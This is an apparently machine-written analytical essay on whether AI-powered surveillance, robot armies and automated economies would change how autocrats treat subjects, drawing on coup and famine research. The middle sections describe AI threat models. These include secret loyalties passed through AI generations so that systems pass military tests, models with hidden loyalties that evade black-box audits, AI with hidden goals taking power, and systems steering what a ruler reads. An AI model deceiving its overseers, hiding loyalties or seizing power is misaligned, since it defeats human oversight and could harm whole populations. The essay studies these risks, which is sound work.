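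Surveillance can also fail to prevent an uprising, and the ruler may then turn to open violence. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, protests spread to all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with the cameras, it still needed men willing to shoot. Iran is an imperfect test of preventive surveillance, though, because cameras used to detect uncovered hair are not designed to find protest organisers.

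## Would AI soldiers and police end a ruler's fear of being overthrown?

Even a ruler with good surveillance needs armed men, and a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can escape it by keeping his army weak, but then an invader or a rebellion may defeat him.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, which the usual account leaves out. After Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the country still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

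Suppose ruling the country is worth 10 to a general, his present post is worth 4, and losing to either the ruler or the enemy is worth 0. A coup has an 80 per cent chance of success, and attempting one lowers his total by 1 whatever happens. If the army has an 80 per cent chance of beating the country's enemies, staying loyal is worth 3.2 and a coup is worth 5.4, so he attempts one. If the enemy is so strong that the army has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, staying loyal is worth 0.8 and a coup is worth 0.6, so he stays loyal.

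In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how strong his enemies are can always prevent a coup by limiting what he gives the army, though he may then lose to them. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemies than the ruler does. The ruler gives the general enough weapons to fight a large threat, and the general, who knows the threat is small, uses them to take power.

An army can also bring down a ruler by declining to put down an uprising. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear capable armies mainly for this reason. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save the old ruler.

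### Replacing the people who can refuse

AI might remove the dilemma by replacing human soldiers. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators now rely on other people to fight and govern for them, and have to earn their support. Sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, and its makers could train it to obey one person. The report is mostly about how someone might use such AI to seize power, including in a democracy, but an autocrat already in power could also use it.

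A ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop other units from intervening, and a robot guard of that size might also be enough to prevent one.

A ruler might gain total control of an army's AI soldiers without anyone deciding to give it to him. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so his demand that the machines obey him can look legitimate. In a crisis, the army might also rush them into service before anyone has decided what they should do if he gives an illegal order.

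Human forces restrain a government in ways that machines might not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how forces may turn on a government, or let others overthrow it, if it badly harms the people they are recruited from. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders, and unlike robots, they may have relatives in the crowd they are told to attack. Forethought adds that AI workers could make strikes useless, and that a ruler who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with machines.

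Rulers could not replace their soldiers and police with AI when Forethought published its report in April 2025. Doing so would require AI that outperforms human experts at tasks such as military planning, and robots that can do a soldier's work.

In selectorate theory, the winning coalition could then shrink towards one person. The ruler would still depend on that person and, judging by the earlier example, would have to pay almost as much for support as before. With a selectorate of 1,000 and a budget of $1,000,000, he had to pay his ten supporters about $502,500 a year in total. Suppose he now needs only the engineer who maintains his robots. A challenger could offer that engineer the whole $1,000,000 this year, followed by a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping the job. To match this, the ruler would have to pay the engineer about $500,250 a year.

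Cutting the coalition from ten people to one therefore saves the ruler only about $2,000. If only five people in the country could do the engineer's job, he would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping it under a challenger, and his price would rise to about $556,000. The ruler's costs disappear only when he needs nobody. So one indispensable engineer could be as much of a problem as ten generals, though this is an inference from a model built for human supporters.

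### The new palace guard

Whoever trains, repairs or can tamper with the machines would be in much the same position as the commander of a palace guard. Forethought worries mainly that such people could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else.

The head of an AI company might start by replacing his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could order them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of AI. Each generation would then build it into the next, and eventually into weapons that an army bought. The army would presumably test the weapons carefully, but the AI systems that designed them would have spent years working to pass those tests. A foreign government or a senior employee could do the same, though Forethought thinks company leaders are the greatest danger.

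Hackers could take control of the machines without help from the people who built them. If AI from a single project had designed most of an army's weapons, the weapons might share flaws that would let one group disable some of them and capture the rest.

Plots of this kind would need very few people. To win over ten regiments, a plotter has to approach ten commanders, and if each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the plot has only a 35 per cent chance of staying secret. A technician who can alter the software of ten robot regiments doesn't have to approach anyone, so the ruler's informers would have nothing to report. But the ruler might have only fifty technicians to watch instead of several thousand officers. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

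Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, divide command so that nobody controls enough machines for a coup, and fit the machines with remote off-switches. An autocrat might copy some of this as a new form of coup-proofing. But dividing command among subordinates would make him dependent on people again, and anyone who got hold of the off-switch could disarm him.

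The machines might also remove the ruler in pursuit of their own goals. Forethought considers a coup staged with AI that has hidden goals nobody intended. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictator could become the puppet of his own AI. Even without a robot uprising, a system that chose which reports the ruler read could influence whom he trusted and whom he arrested.

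Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them, but they can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. They also can't count on its loyalty, because it can only imitate devotion to the nation or the party. Hackers can reach it from abroad, and the labour savings that make AI attractive will leave more citizens out of work and angry.

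This argument comes from legal theory and uses no data on actual regimes, and some of it seems too strong. A ruler doesn't need his weapons to feel loyalty if they reliably obey him. He could also shut down or retrain a disobedient system, which would serve him better than punishing it. But he can do that only if he notices the disobedience in time.

### Can anyone check what a machine will do?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers still can't guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

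The evidence suggests AI is getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still finds monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend is reversing on its own.

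Secret loyalties may be especially hard to find from the outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to have a hidden loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, but checks of the training data reliably found the samples that had caused it.

None of these tests involved weapons, and detection methods may improve. But a ruler who can't read training data would have to trust someone who can. That person could overlook a real secret loyalty, or invent one to get rid of a rival, much as Stalin's investigators invented spies.

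### Before automation is complete

No ruler has yet automated his army, so we can only infer what would happen during and after the change, mostly from research on human armies.

While a ruler has only a few robots, officers and officials can still remove him, and so can crowds if the soldiers stand aside. They may see this as their last chance. Suppose a coup has a 40 per cent chance of success and is worth 10 to a general if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so attempting one is worth 4. The ruler plans to replace him with robots next year and offers him a pension worth 5. The general would accept if he trusted the offer, but once the robots are in place, the ruler can cancel the pension without risk. If the general thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the ruler will keep paying, the pension is worth only 3.5 to him, so he attempts the coup.

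This is the commitment problem again, and it gives the ruler a reason to purge the general first. Automation would also make the purge easier, because a machine could fill the general's post. Normally a ruler who removes an able commander has to find another and hope that he is loyal. Each delivery of robots would weaken the officers further, and Sudduth's research suggests that rulers purge when the elite is weak. The motive to purge is therefore probably stronger in this period than it is today.

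A careful ruler might avoid the confrontation by taking power in small steps, as in Svolik's model. He could introduce the machines as supply trucks and border drones, and give them control of the capital only when officers could no longer stop him.

A foreign threat would also help the ruler. By McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning, officers who face a dangerous enemy have less to gain from a coup. They would presumably also want the new weapons themselves. The risk of a coup would be greatest if the ruler justified automation by citing a foreign threat that his officers knew to be small, because they could then guess that the machines were meant for use against them.

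### After automation, with rivals abroad

Once machines do the fighting and policing, generals and ministers can no longer remove the ruler by themselves. Foreign governments still can, by invading or by hacking the machines, and so can the technicians who maintain them. The AI systems might also remove him.

Many rulers would probably have to buy their machines from abroad, because few organisations were developing the most advanced AI in 2025 and Forethought expects the number to shrink further. A dictator whose police robots came from a foreign company could lose power if that company's government ordered it to switch them off. He couldn't purge the people who controlled the robots, as he could purge his own palace guard.

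A ruler with his own AI industry would face a new form of the guardianship dilemma. AI that could defeat a rival power's AI could probably also deceive or remove its owner. He could use weaker systems that his experts understood better, but then he might lose a war. If AI keeps getting harder to monitor as it grows more capable, this trade-off will get worse.

In this period, the ruler would have less reason to purge generals, who would no longer command anything, and more reason to purge technicians. But a purge would protect the ruler less than it does now, because arresting a general ends his part in a plot, while an instruction that a technician has hidden in the software would remain there after the technician's arrest.

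Suppose the ruler learns that one of his twenty engineers has planted such an instruction, but not which one. If he shoots all twenty, he kills the traitor but also loses the people who could find and remove the instruction, while his rivals abroad keep their engineers. He has good reason to keep his engineers alive and under guard. That reason would disappear if AI could do their work, and so would most of their ability to threaten him. Purges in this period would therefore reach far fewer people than Stalin's did, though those few might be in great danger.

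### With no rival left

Forethought thinks very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all the others. Whoever seized power there could effectively control the world, and might use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

No foreign army could then remove the ruler. The remaining dangers would be the machines and anyone still able to alter or command them. An heir might be one of these people, because a ruler who shared authority over the machines with him would also give him a way to take power early.

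A ruler with no enemy to fight could make do with less capable guards. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who faces only a negligible outside threat may do best to hire no general. Similarly, he might retire his most powerful AI and rely on simpler machines that were easier to check. If those machines needed no human help, purging people would no longer make him safer.

If the ruler still needed even a few technicians, though, each of them would be more tempted to seize power than any general is today. A general who seizes power has to face the country's enemies, but a technician who seized control of this ruler's machines would control the whole world and have no enemies abroad. The ruler would then have a motive to purge very few people, but that motive could be as strong as ever.

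The ruler would also have to believe he was safe. Tests can reveal that an AI is secretly loyal to someone else, but passing them doesn't prove that it isn't. A ruler who, like Stalin, refused to be reassured by a lack of evidence would keep looking for someone who had corrupted his machines.

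## How do rulers treat people they neither need nor fear?

If machines could do the work of a ruler's soldiers, they could probably do most of his other subjects' work too. He would then have less reason to fear people, but also less reason to keep them fed and healthy. The table groups people by whether the ruler has reason to fear them and whether he needs them fed and healthy. For each group, it gives the treatment that the structural explanation predicts and an example.

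| | Could threaten the ruler | Could not threaten him |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to him | Co-optation or close control: during the campaign against the kulaks, Soviet officials checked soldiers' mail but tried to spare their families. | Investment: in the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang used his army to protect the people he taxed from bandits. |
| Not useful to him | Elimination: Mehmed III had his 19 brothers strangled when he became sultan in 1595. | Neglect: Equatorial Guinea earns a great deal from oil, but most of its people live in abject poverty. |

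These are only tendencies. Stalin's generals were both useful and dangerous, and he had hundreds of them shot, presumably because he thought he could replace them.

### Why usefulness protects people

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people in the warlord Feng's territory preferred him to ordinary bandits, even though warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money. He answered that a "roving bandit" takes everything he can carry, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who means to stay, collects more in the long run by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He also gains by stopping anyone else from robbing, maiming or killing his taxpayers.

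The ruler will even pay for some public goods. If he takes a third of any extra income, he gains from spending another dollar as long as it raises the country's income by more than three dollars. Suppose a canal costs $1 million. If it would raise incomes by $4 million, he builds it because he would collect $1.33 million. If it would raise them by $2 million, he would collect only $667,000, so he doesn't build it, although the country would gain twice what the canal costs.

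Olson compared a ruler who lives off taxing his subjects to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison suggests that such a ruler has no reason to protect people who bring him no revenue, just as a rancher has no reason to water cattle he can't sell.

Even useful people are in danger if the ruler or his agents don't expect to be in their posts next year. A ruler who expects to fall within a year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would bring him in that time. Leopold II needed Congolese villagers to gather rubber, but his soldiers worked for commissions and had little reason to care whether a villager could still work the following year.

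Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. The objection is serious because millions of the people who starved under them were peasants, who grew the food both governments depended on.

### Income that doesn't come from the public

A greedy ruler with oil wells would still profit from the first canal, so oil alone does not remove Olson's incentive. To explain why such rulers often neglect people, we also need to consider what they fear.

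Alastair Smith's *The Perils of Unearned Income* (2008) describes two ways a ruler can respond to a possible revolution. He can provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel, or restrict the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Restrictions also damage the economy, which matters much more to a ruler who relies on taxes than to one who relies on oil or foreign aid.

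Suppose a ruler could calm people equally well by imposing restrictions, which would cut tax revenue by 30 per cent, or by spending $150 million on better public services. If he raises $1 billion entirely from taxes, he would lose $300 million by imposing restrictions, so he pays for the services. If he gets $900 million from oil and $100 million from taxes, he would lose only $30 million, so he chooses restrictions.

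Unearned income doesn't always lead to neglect. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat for decades. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

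Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to provide little welfare unless they see a threat that makes it worthwhile. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If Qaboos built hospitals partly because he feared another rebellion, people whose work a ruler doesn't need can sometimes gain from being dangerous. The table lists elimination as the predicted outcome for such people, but a ruler with plenty of oil money may find it cheaper and safer to buy them off.

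### When disaster strikes

Natural disasters are a good test of neglect because rulers don't cause them but can prepare for them. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found that disasters kill more people in countries where the ruler depends on a small coalition. Greater national wealth was associated with fewer deaths only in countries with large coalitions.

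A study of how disasters affected 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 estimated that a death toll of 10,000 nearly doubled a democratic leader's risk of losing office but made almost no difference to an autocrat's. However, five disasters in a year raised an autocrat's risk by about 20 per cent regardless of how many people died, perhaps because survivors gather in camps, where they can organise.

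After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the military government seems to have seen the survivors as a bigger problem than the deaths. It had made no effort to evacuate people, and within a week soldiers were forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. China's government mounted a large relief operation after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a politically and economically important province, but made only a half-hearted effort after the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai.

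The statistics have weaknesses. When Quiroz Flores and Smith compared each country only with itself over time, the link between coalition size and deaths was no longer clear. They attribute this to how rarely institutions change. Death tolls of 10,000 are also very rare in democracies, so the estimate that such tolls double a leader's risk rests on few cases.

NYU Alumni Magazine compares two earthquakes in Peru. One in 1970, under military rule, killed 66,000 people, while a stronger one in 2001, under democracy, killed fewer than 150. Average income was almost the same in both years. However, the 1970 earthquake also set off an avalanche that buried the town of Yungay, and no government could have stopped it.

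### Who ate in North Korea?

North Korea suffered a famine from about 1994 to 1998. Its farms relied on fertiliser, fuel and electric pumps, which became scarce after the Soviet Union collapsed and China began asking for hard currency. Harvests were falling well before the 1995 floods that the government blamed for the crisis.

In North Korea, between 60 and 70 per cent of the population depended on state rations. Official rations varied with age and occupation, from 800 grams a day for heavy labourers to 300 for preschool children and the elderly (Haggard and Noland, *Famine in North Korea*, 2007). The government also classed families as "core", "wavering" or "hostile", which influenced their jobs and where they could live. Core families had a better chance of living in Pyongyang, the capital, and from the late 1950s the government had moved many hostile ones to remote areas. Haggard and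 Noland estimate that about four million of the country's 22 million people had some protection from the worst hunger through the army, the party or residence in Pyongyang. Many of them still went hungry at times.

North Korea's northeast suffered most. It grew little grain, and its coastal cities had been the centre of the country's heavy industry. When fuel and materials ran out, the factories stopped and their workers had little left to offer the government. In 1994, after a poor harvest there, the government apparently stopped sending the region grain.

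Foreign aid was also slow to reach the northeast. The government insisted on receiving food at a west-coast port, although transport across the country had broken down. It did not allow direct shipments to the northeastern port of Chongjin until 1997. Eastern ports received only 18 per cent of the World Food Programme's aid in 1997–98, although about a third of the population had lived in the eastern provinces.

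Good Friends, a South Korean aid group, asked refugees in China what had happened to their families. The refugees said that 6 per cent of the soldiers in their families had died, compared with 12 per cent of office workers, 18 per cent of manual labourers and 46 per cent of people without jobs. This fits the idea that the state fed those it needed. But refugees are not a random sample, and the jobless probably included many old people.

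### How many died?

The North Korean government admitted to about 220,000 famine deaths. *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (Natsios, 1999) put the number at two to three million, and some estimates reached 3.5 million.

The highest figures come largely from applying refugees' accounts to the whole country. A Johns Hopkins University team calculated from interviews that nearly 12 per cent of the people in one badly affected province died between 1995 and 1997. Haggard and Noland point out that even if everyone outside the protected four million had died at that rate, the total would be only about two million. They prefer estimates of 600,000 to one million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

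### Triage, incompetence or punishment?

Natsios, who later ran the US government's aid agency, thinks the authorities "triaged" the northeast, giving it up to save food for other places. Haggard and Noland are more cautious, saying the government may have held back grain to protect favoured regions, or may have had too little grain and too few working trains.

Incompetence made the famine worse. The government tried to take back grain it had already given to farmers, then cut their yearly ration from 167 to 107 kilograms after the 1995 harvest. Farmers responded by hiding food or harvesting it early. About half of the 1996 maize crop disappeared before it reached the state, and Kim Jong-il, the country's ruler, complained in a speech that the army was short of rice.

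But incompetence doesn't explain why the North Korean government bought less food abroad as foreign aid arrived. Haggard and Noland (2005), in *Hunger and Human Rights*, report that in 1999 the government cut commercial grain imports to less than 200,000 tonnes and bought 40 MiG-21 fighter planes and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan. They also calculate that total food supplies exceeded the population's minimum needs in every year of the famine, though these figures include grain that farmers hid or that never reached the hungry.

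There is less evidence of punishment. Haggard and Noland found no evidence that the North Korean government deliberately starved particular parts of the general population, even though *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine* describes their charges against it as the strongest in a series of critical reports. They do suspect deliberate starvation in the political prison camps, which held about 200,000 people, because refugees described rations there as far below subsistence.

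Outside the camps, the famine seems to have been mostly neglect made worse by incompetence. The government may not have known how bad conditions were in the northeast, but it denied that the region had a particular problem and restricted the foreigners who could have corrected it. A ruler who needed the people there alive would have had good reason to find out how they were doing.

### Does neglect kill more people than cruelty?

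The Soviet government shot about 0.4 per cent of its population during the Great Terror. North Korea's famine killed roughly ten times that share of the country's population, without the government having to order anyone's death.

Other famines killed far more people. Haggard and Noland list seven to eight million deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–34 and 30 to 33 million in the Chinese famine of 1958–62, though estimates of both vary widely. By comparison, Mao's government executed about 700,000 people in its campaign against counter-revolutionaries.

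However, neglect alone doesn't explain most of these famine deaths. Both governments took grain from the peasants who had grown it, and Haggard and Noland count Ukraine under Stalin as a case of deliberate starvation. The deadliest famines show that hunger can kill many more people than firing squads, but they are poor evidence about how rulers treat people they don't need, because Stalin and Mao wanted a great deal from peasants and paid close attention to them.

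Equatorial Guinea is closer to a case of pure neglect. In 2010, about 100 more young children died there for every 1,000 born than in Oman. In a country with 30,000 births a year, that gap would mean 3,000 extra deaths a year, or 90,000 over three decades. Because these deaths happen one at a time and have medical causes, few people would count them among a dictator's victims. Not all of them would be the ruler's fault, since Oman may have had other advantages.

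### If nobody's work is needed

Drago and Laine argue that AI could create an "intelligence curse" that puts most of humanity in the position of people in a badly run oil state. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can help decide who holds power, by voting or threatening to rebel. If AI does almost all the work, the first reason disappears. States would live on taxes from companies that own or use AI, and would gain nothing by educating workers whom no one would hire.

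Drago and Laine expect the curse of AI to be stronger than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, and an oil state still needs people to work the wells, run the ministries and serve in the army. AI keeps improving and might eventually do all of these jobs. They also reject the common reply that people will always want human teachers. They say parents may want them, but the state would have no incentive to fund the schools.

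Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite $24 trillion in untapped minerals. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, so they can't have freed the government from needing taxpayers, and the country has also suffered long wars. Norway, which they list among the states that live largely on oil, has one of the world's most generous welfare systems. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so voters could still remove a government after it came to depend less on their taxes.

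Norway's example gives little reassurance to people under an autocrat, because they can't vote him out. If he had reliable robot police, his subjects couldn't threaten him either. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that institutions alone would not be a stable safeguard, so they also want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

### Would wealth make kindness cheap?

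Even if people lose both kinds of influence, a ruler need not neglect them, because an automated economy could be enormously rich. Suppose he has 20 million subjects and a decent life costs $2,000 a year per person, or $40 billion in total. If his income is $50 billion, providing for them takes 80 per cent of it. If AI raises his income to $5 trillion, it takes 0.8 per cent. He would then need only a little goodwill, or a mild wish to be admired, to provide for them. Drago and Laine accept part of this argument. They count affluence among the reasons states treat people better than they once did, and they expect AI to increase it.

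But in the past, rulers have failed to meet people's basic needs even when doing so would have cost little. Haggard and Noland estimate that a person needs at least about 167 kilograms of grain a year, which would cost $25 at an illustrative price of $150 a tonne. North Korea's government still chose to cut its food imports during a famine. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have paid for clinics many times over.

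A very rich ruler might also find other uses for the money. Olson observed that an autocrat's palaces cost his subjects much less than his appetite for military power, prestige and territory. That appetite could grow with his income. Drago and Laine add that a state which taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind states that didn't. A ruler who believed that 0.8 per cent of his income could decide a war might refuse to spend it on people who could not help him win, though this pressure would last only as long as he had rivals.

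## Would a ruler who could not be overthrown be less cruel?

If fear makes rulers cruel, a ruler with nothing to fear from subordinates, subjects or foreign rivals should be less cruel. No ruler has ever been that secure, and AI may never make one so, but people already disagree about what such a ruler would do.

Tom Davidson suggests in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a bad person might behave better once his power was secure. Bad people often harm others because they gain something by it, and someone who already leads the world and has "amazing technology and material abundance" has less to gain. Davidson offers this only as a partial reassurance. On balance, he leans towards thinking that a human who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over by itself.

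### The hopeful argument

In 2026 an optimist and a critic debated a stronger claim, that secure power also makes a ruler a better person over time.

The optimist thinks most of the suffering under dictators came from greed, fear and bad information, and little from pleasure in cruelty. One of his examples is the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan, who promised Khrushchev he would triple its meat production. He slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace.

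An obedient AI far more capable than any human could remove all three causes. The ruler would need nobody's labour or land, nobody could overthrow him, and he could ask his AI what was really happening. Kindness would then require little sacrifice, so slightly more goodwill than ill will towards other people would be enough to make him kind. The optimist thinks the vast majority of people have that much.

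The optimist also expects safety to make a ruler better, because competition for power makes people worse by rewarding suspicion and ruthlessness. On this view, a secure ruler could listen to criticism without being in danger from his critics. Over decades or centuries, he would drop old grudges and notice contradictions in his beliefs. He would also be unlikely to commit himself permanently to a bad plan, since that would mean giving up his own freedom.

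The optimist puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. He admits these are unreliable guesses on a question hardly anyone has analysed. A basically good ruler might make a huge moral mistake, such as not recognising that some AI systems can suffer, and never correct it. The early years could be rough. The optimist would rather nobody built such AI until people understood it better, and he defends one-person control mainly as less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons.

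Even if his estimates are right, they are less comforting than they sound, because the outcome could be permanent. A 95 per cent chance of a good future and a 5 per cent chance of a very bad one is better than a future that is neither good nor bad only if the very bad future is less than 19 times as bad as the good one is good. If the risk is 10 per cent, the limit is 9 times.

### Does the motive disappear?

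Secure power would remove the main motive for purges, but rulers also use force to get their way. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter 2014) assumes that states and their opponents are in conflict over some policy or good, and that authorities repress people to stay in office. A ruler who could not be overthrown would not need repression to stay in office, but the conflict over policy would remain. The critic imagines a well-meaning ruler whose strong religious or political beliefs lead them to force gay people into conversion therapy or try to create a new kind of citizen.

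A secure ruler might also want admiration. One reader of the debate pointed out that many people in no physical danger still worry about what others think of them. The optimist replied that this worry puts much less pressure on a ruler than the fear that his enemies will torture his family, and that the easiest way to win admiration is to give people what they want. He conceded that a ruler could have his AI make everyone admire him instead, and that being horrible impresses some audiences.

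*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on how security affects people with a little power. Some volunteers led small groups, while others worked as equals. Some leaders knew they would stay in charge, and others knew they might lose the position. Maner and Case describe the tasks in a later review, *Dominance and Prestige*. In one, the experimenter said that one group member was especially good at the task, building a puzzle. Leaders with a strong desire for dominance gave this person a stopwatch and let less able people build the puzzle. In other experiments, such leaders excluded the most skilled member and kept an inept one, or withheld useful clues from the group.

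They did these things only when they could lose their position. When it was secure, even highly dominant leaders shared the clues freely. In later experiments from the same laboratory, insecure leaders also stopped skilled subordinates from communicating with the rest of the group, much as a ruler might keep his generals apart. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does.

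These results fit the hopeful argument well and also support the optimist's reply about admiration. Leaders who mainly wanted respect treated the skilled member as an ally whether or not their position was secure. But the group could withhold that respect, and people could not do so if an AI had made them admire their ruler.

The secure leaders also differed from an absolute ruler in that an experimenter guaranteed their position and could presumably have stopped them from abusing it. They had a task that their group could help them with. A ruler with secure power would have no overseer and might have no use for his subjects. Maner and Mead found that even insecure leaders stopped acting selfishly when their group was competing against another, but a ruler of the whole world would have no such rival.

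A ruler can also feel insecure about his competence, even if his office is secure. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies in which powerful people became more aggressive if they felt incompetent in the area where they had power. In the two studies that boosted people's sense of their own worth, the aggression disappeared. A ruler whose machines did nearly everything better than he could might feel more incompetent than any ruler before him.

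Weick, Vasiljevic and Sedikides (2018), in *Taming the Lion*, argue that power alone does little to make people aggressive. Their survey of 100 people, nearly all students, found no clear overall link between power and aggression. But powerful people tended to have higher self-esteem, and among people with the same self-esteem, the more powerful were more aggressive. A second study put 260 students into groups of two managers and two assistants. Together with earlier data from 86 adults and 128 employees of a federal agency, it suggested that feeling respected, like self-esteem, reduces conflict. *Low Power and High Psychopathy* (2025) also linked a lack of power to aggression. In its two studies of couples, people who felt they had little power in the relationship were more psychologically aggressive towards their partners.

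This research gives some reason to think that insecurity makes powerful people worse, but much of it is fragile. FORRT, an open-science group, catalogues attempts to repeat published findings. Its *Psychological Science* list has no entry for Fast and Chen's work, and its *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* list has none for Maner and Mead's. One of Fast and Chen's studies had people recall a role to make them feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports two preregistered studies in which common methods of this general kind failed to change people's sense of power.

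These experiments would be weak evidence about absolute power even if they were perfectly reliable. The volunteers held power over a puzzle or a small payment, usually for less than an afternoon, and the worst they could do was treat someone unfairly. The experiments can show whether insecurity makes people treat others better or worse, but not how a person would behave after 20 years of having every order obeyed.

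### Does the habit persist?

Another reader thought the optimist had drawn the wrong lesson from history. If past rulers were willing to torture people for a modest profit, they might do it for amusement once profit no longer mattered. The optimist replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that ordinary people do bad things under pressure.

Both could be right about different rulers. Suppose a ruler cares a thousandth as much about a subject's dollar as about his own. He will take $500 from the subject if he can use it, because he gains $500 and feels the subject's loss as only 50 cents. But once he is so rich that another dollar is worth less than a tenth of a cent to him, he will give it away. Great wealth can therefore make a nearly indifferent ruler generous, but not one who doesn't care about other people at all or likes to see them suffer.

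Fear and anger can also outlast the danger that caused them. Khoury (2014) found that power made people who had been wronged more likely to take revenge. But when they were assured that the wrong would not happen again, powerful victims were less likely to seek revenge and more likely to forgive. This supports the hopeful argument that a ruler who could not be overthrown would be less cruel, since secure power would give the ruler a very strong assurance of that kind.

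Becoming used to power may take time, however. *Power and revenge*, by Strelan and Weick, reports four experiments in which a brief experience of power made people who were used to power less vengeful and people who were not used to it more vengeful. One experiment relied on a powerful pose, and FORRT lists two failed replications and one mixed result for the best-known study of power posing. If the finding is right despite this, a ruler would be most dangerous soon after his victory, and he could kill all his old enemies before he became less vengeful.

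The claim that secure power would make a ruler morally better has less support. Critics think moral progress often comes from discomfort, and that comfort makes people complacent. One of them imagines a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish and who faces only the difficulties they ask for. We wouldn't expect that child to become a wise adult. The optimist answered that the ruler's values needn't change, because ordinary human values would produce good results if someone applied them with enough power and intelligence. That may be true, but it gives up the claim that security improves the ruler and makes the outcome depend on the ruler's initial character.

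A ruler who chooses a bad future may never change his mind, though the optimist also finds this hard to believe. A long reign helps only if he stays able to change it. Suppose that each year he has a 1 per cent chance of asking his AI to help him become wiser, and a 2 per cent chance of altering himself or the AI so that he will never ask. However long he rules, his chance of becoming wiser is at most one in three.

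An AI that flattered the ruler would make such a mistake more likely. The critic points out that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and expects them to choose an AI that flatters them too. The optimist thinks a highly capable AI would flatter its owner only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked. But many dictators have chosen flatterers without apparent embarrassment. Glad's work on tyrants also suggests that a narcissistic ruler loses touch with reality after consolidating power, whereas he should improve if the hopeful argument is right. The tyrants she studied still had enemies, though, so their decline doesn't show what complete security would do.

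### What would restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty?

A ruler who could not be overthrown would probably have won power in a struggle, and such struggles tend to favour the ruthless. Davidson thinks the winner could well be self-obsessed and manipulative, and he warns that humans, unlike most imaginable AI systems, sometimes harm others out of sadism or revenge.

The laboratory evidence is weakest here. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of research on power, argues that we must separate the effects of power from the disposition to seek it. Experiments do this by giving power to volunteers at random, so they mainly show how power affects ordinary people. Maner and Mead also measured how much each volunteer wanted dominance, but a volunteer who likes giving orders is very different from someone who has fought his way to control of the world.

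The optimist notes that power also goes to people whom others trust. That is probably true where a leader needs many willing supporters, but less so where he can win by force. The optimist guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that such people are more common among the powerful. If sadists start at 1 per cent and have the same twofold advantage as the ruthless politicians in the earlier example, they will make up about 14 per cent of the survivors after four struggles for power, which is above the top of his range for a very bad outcome.

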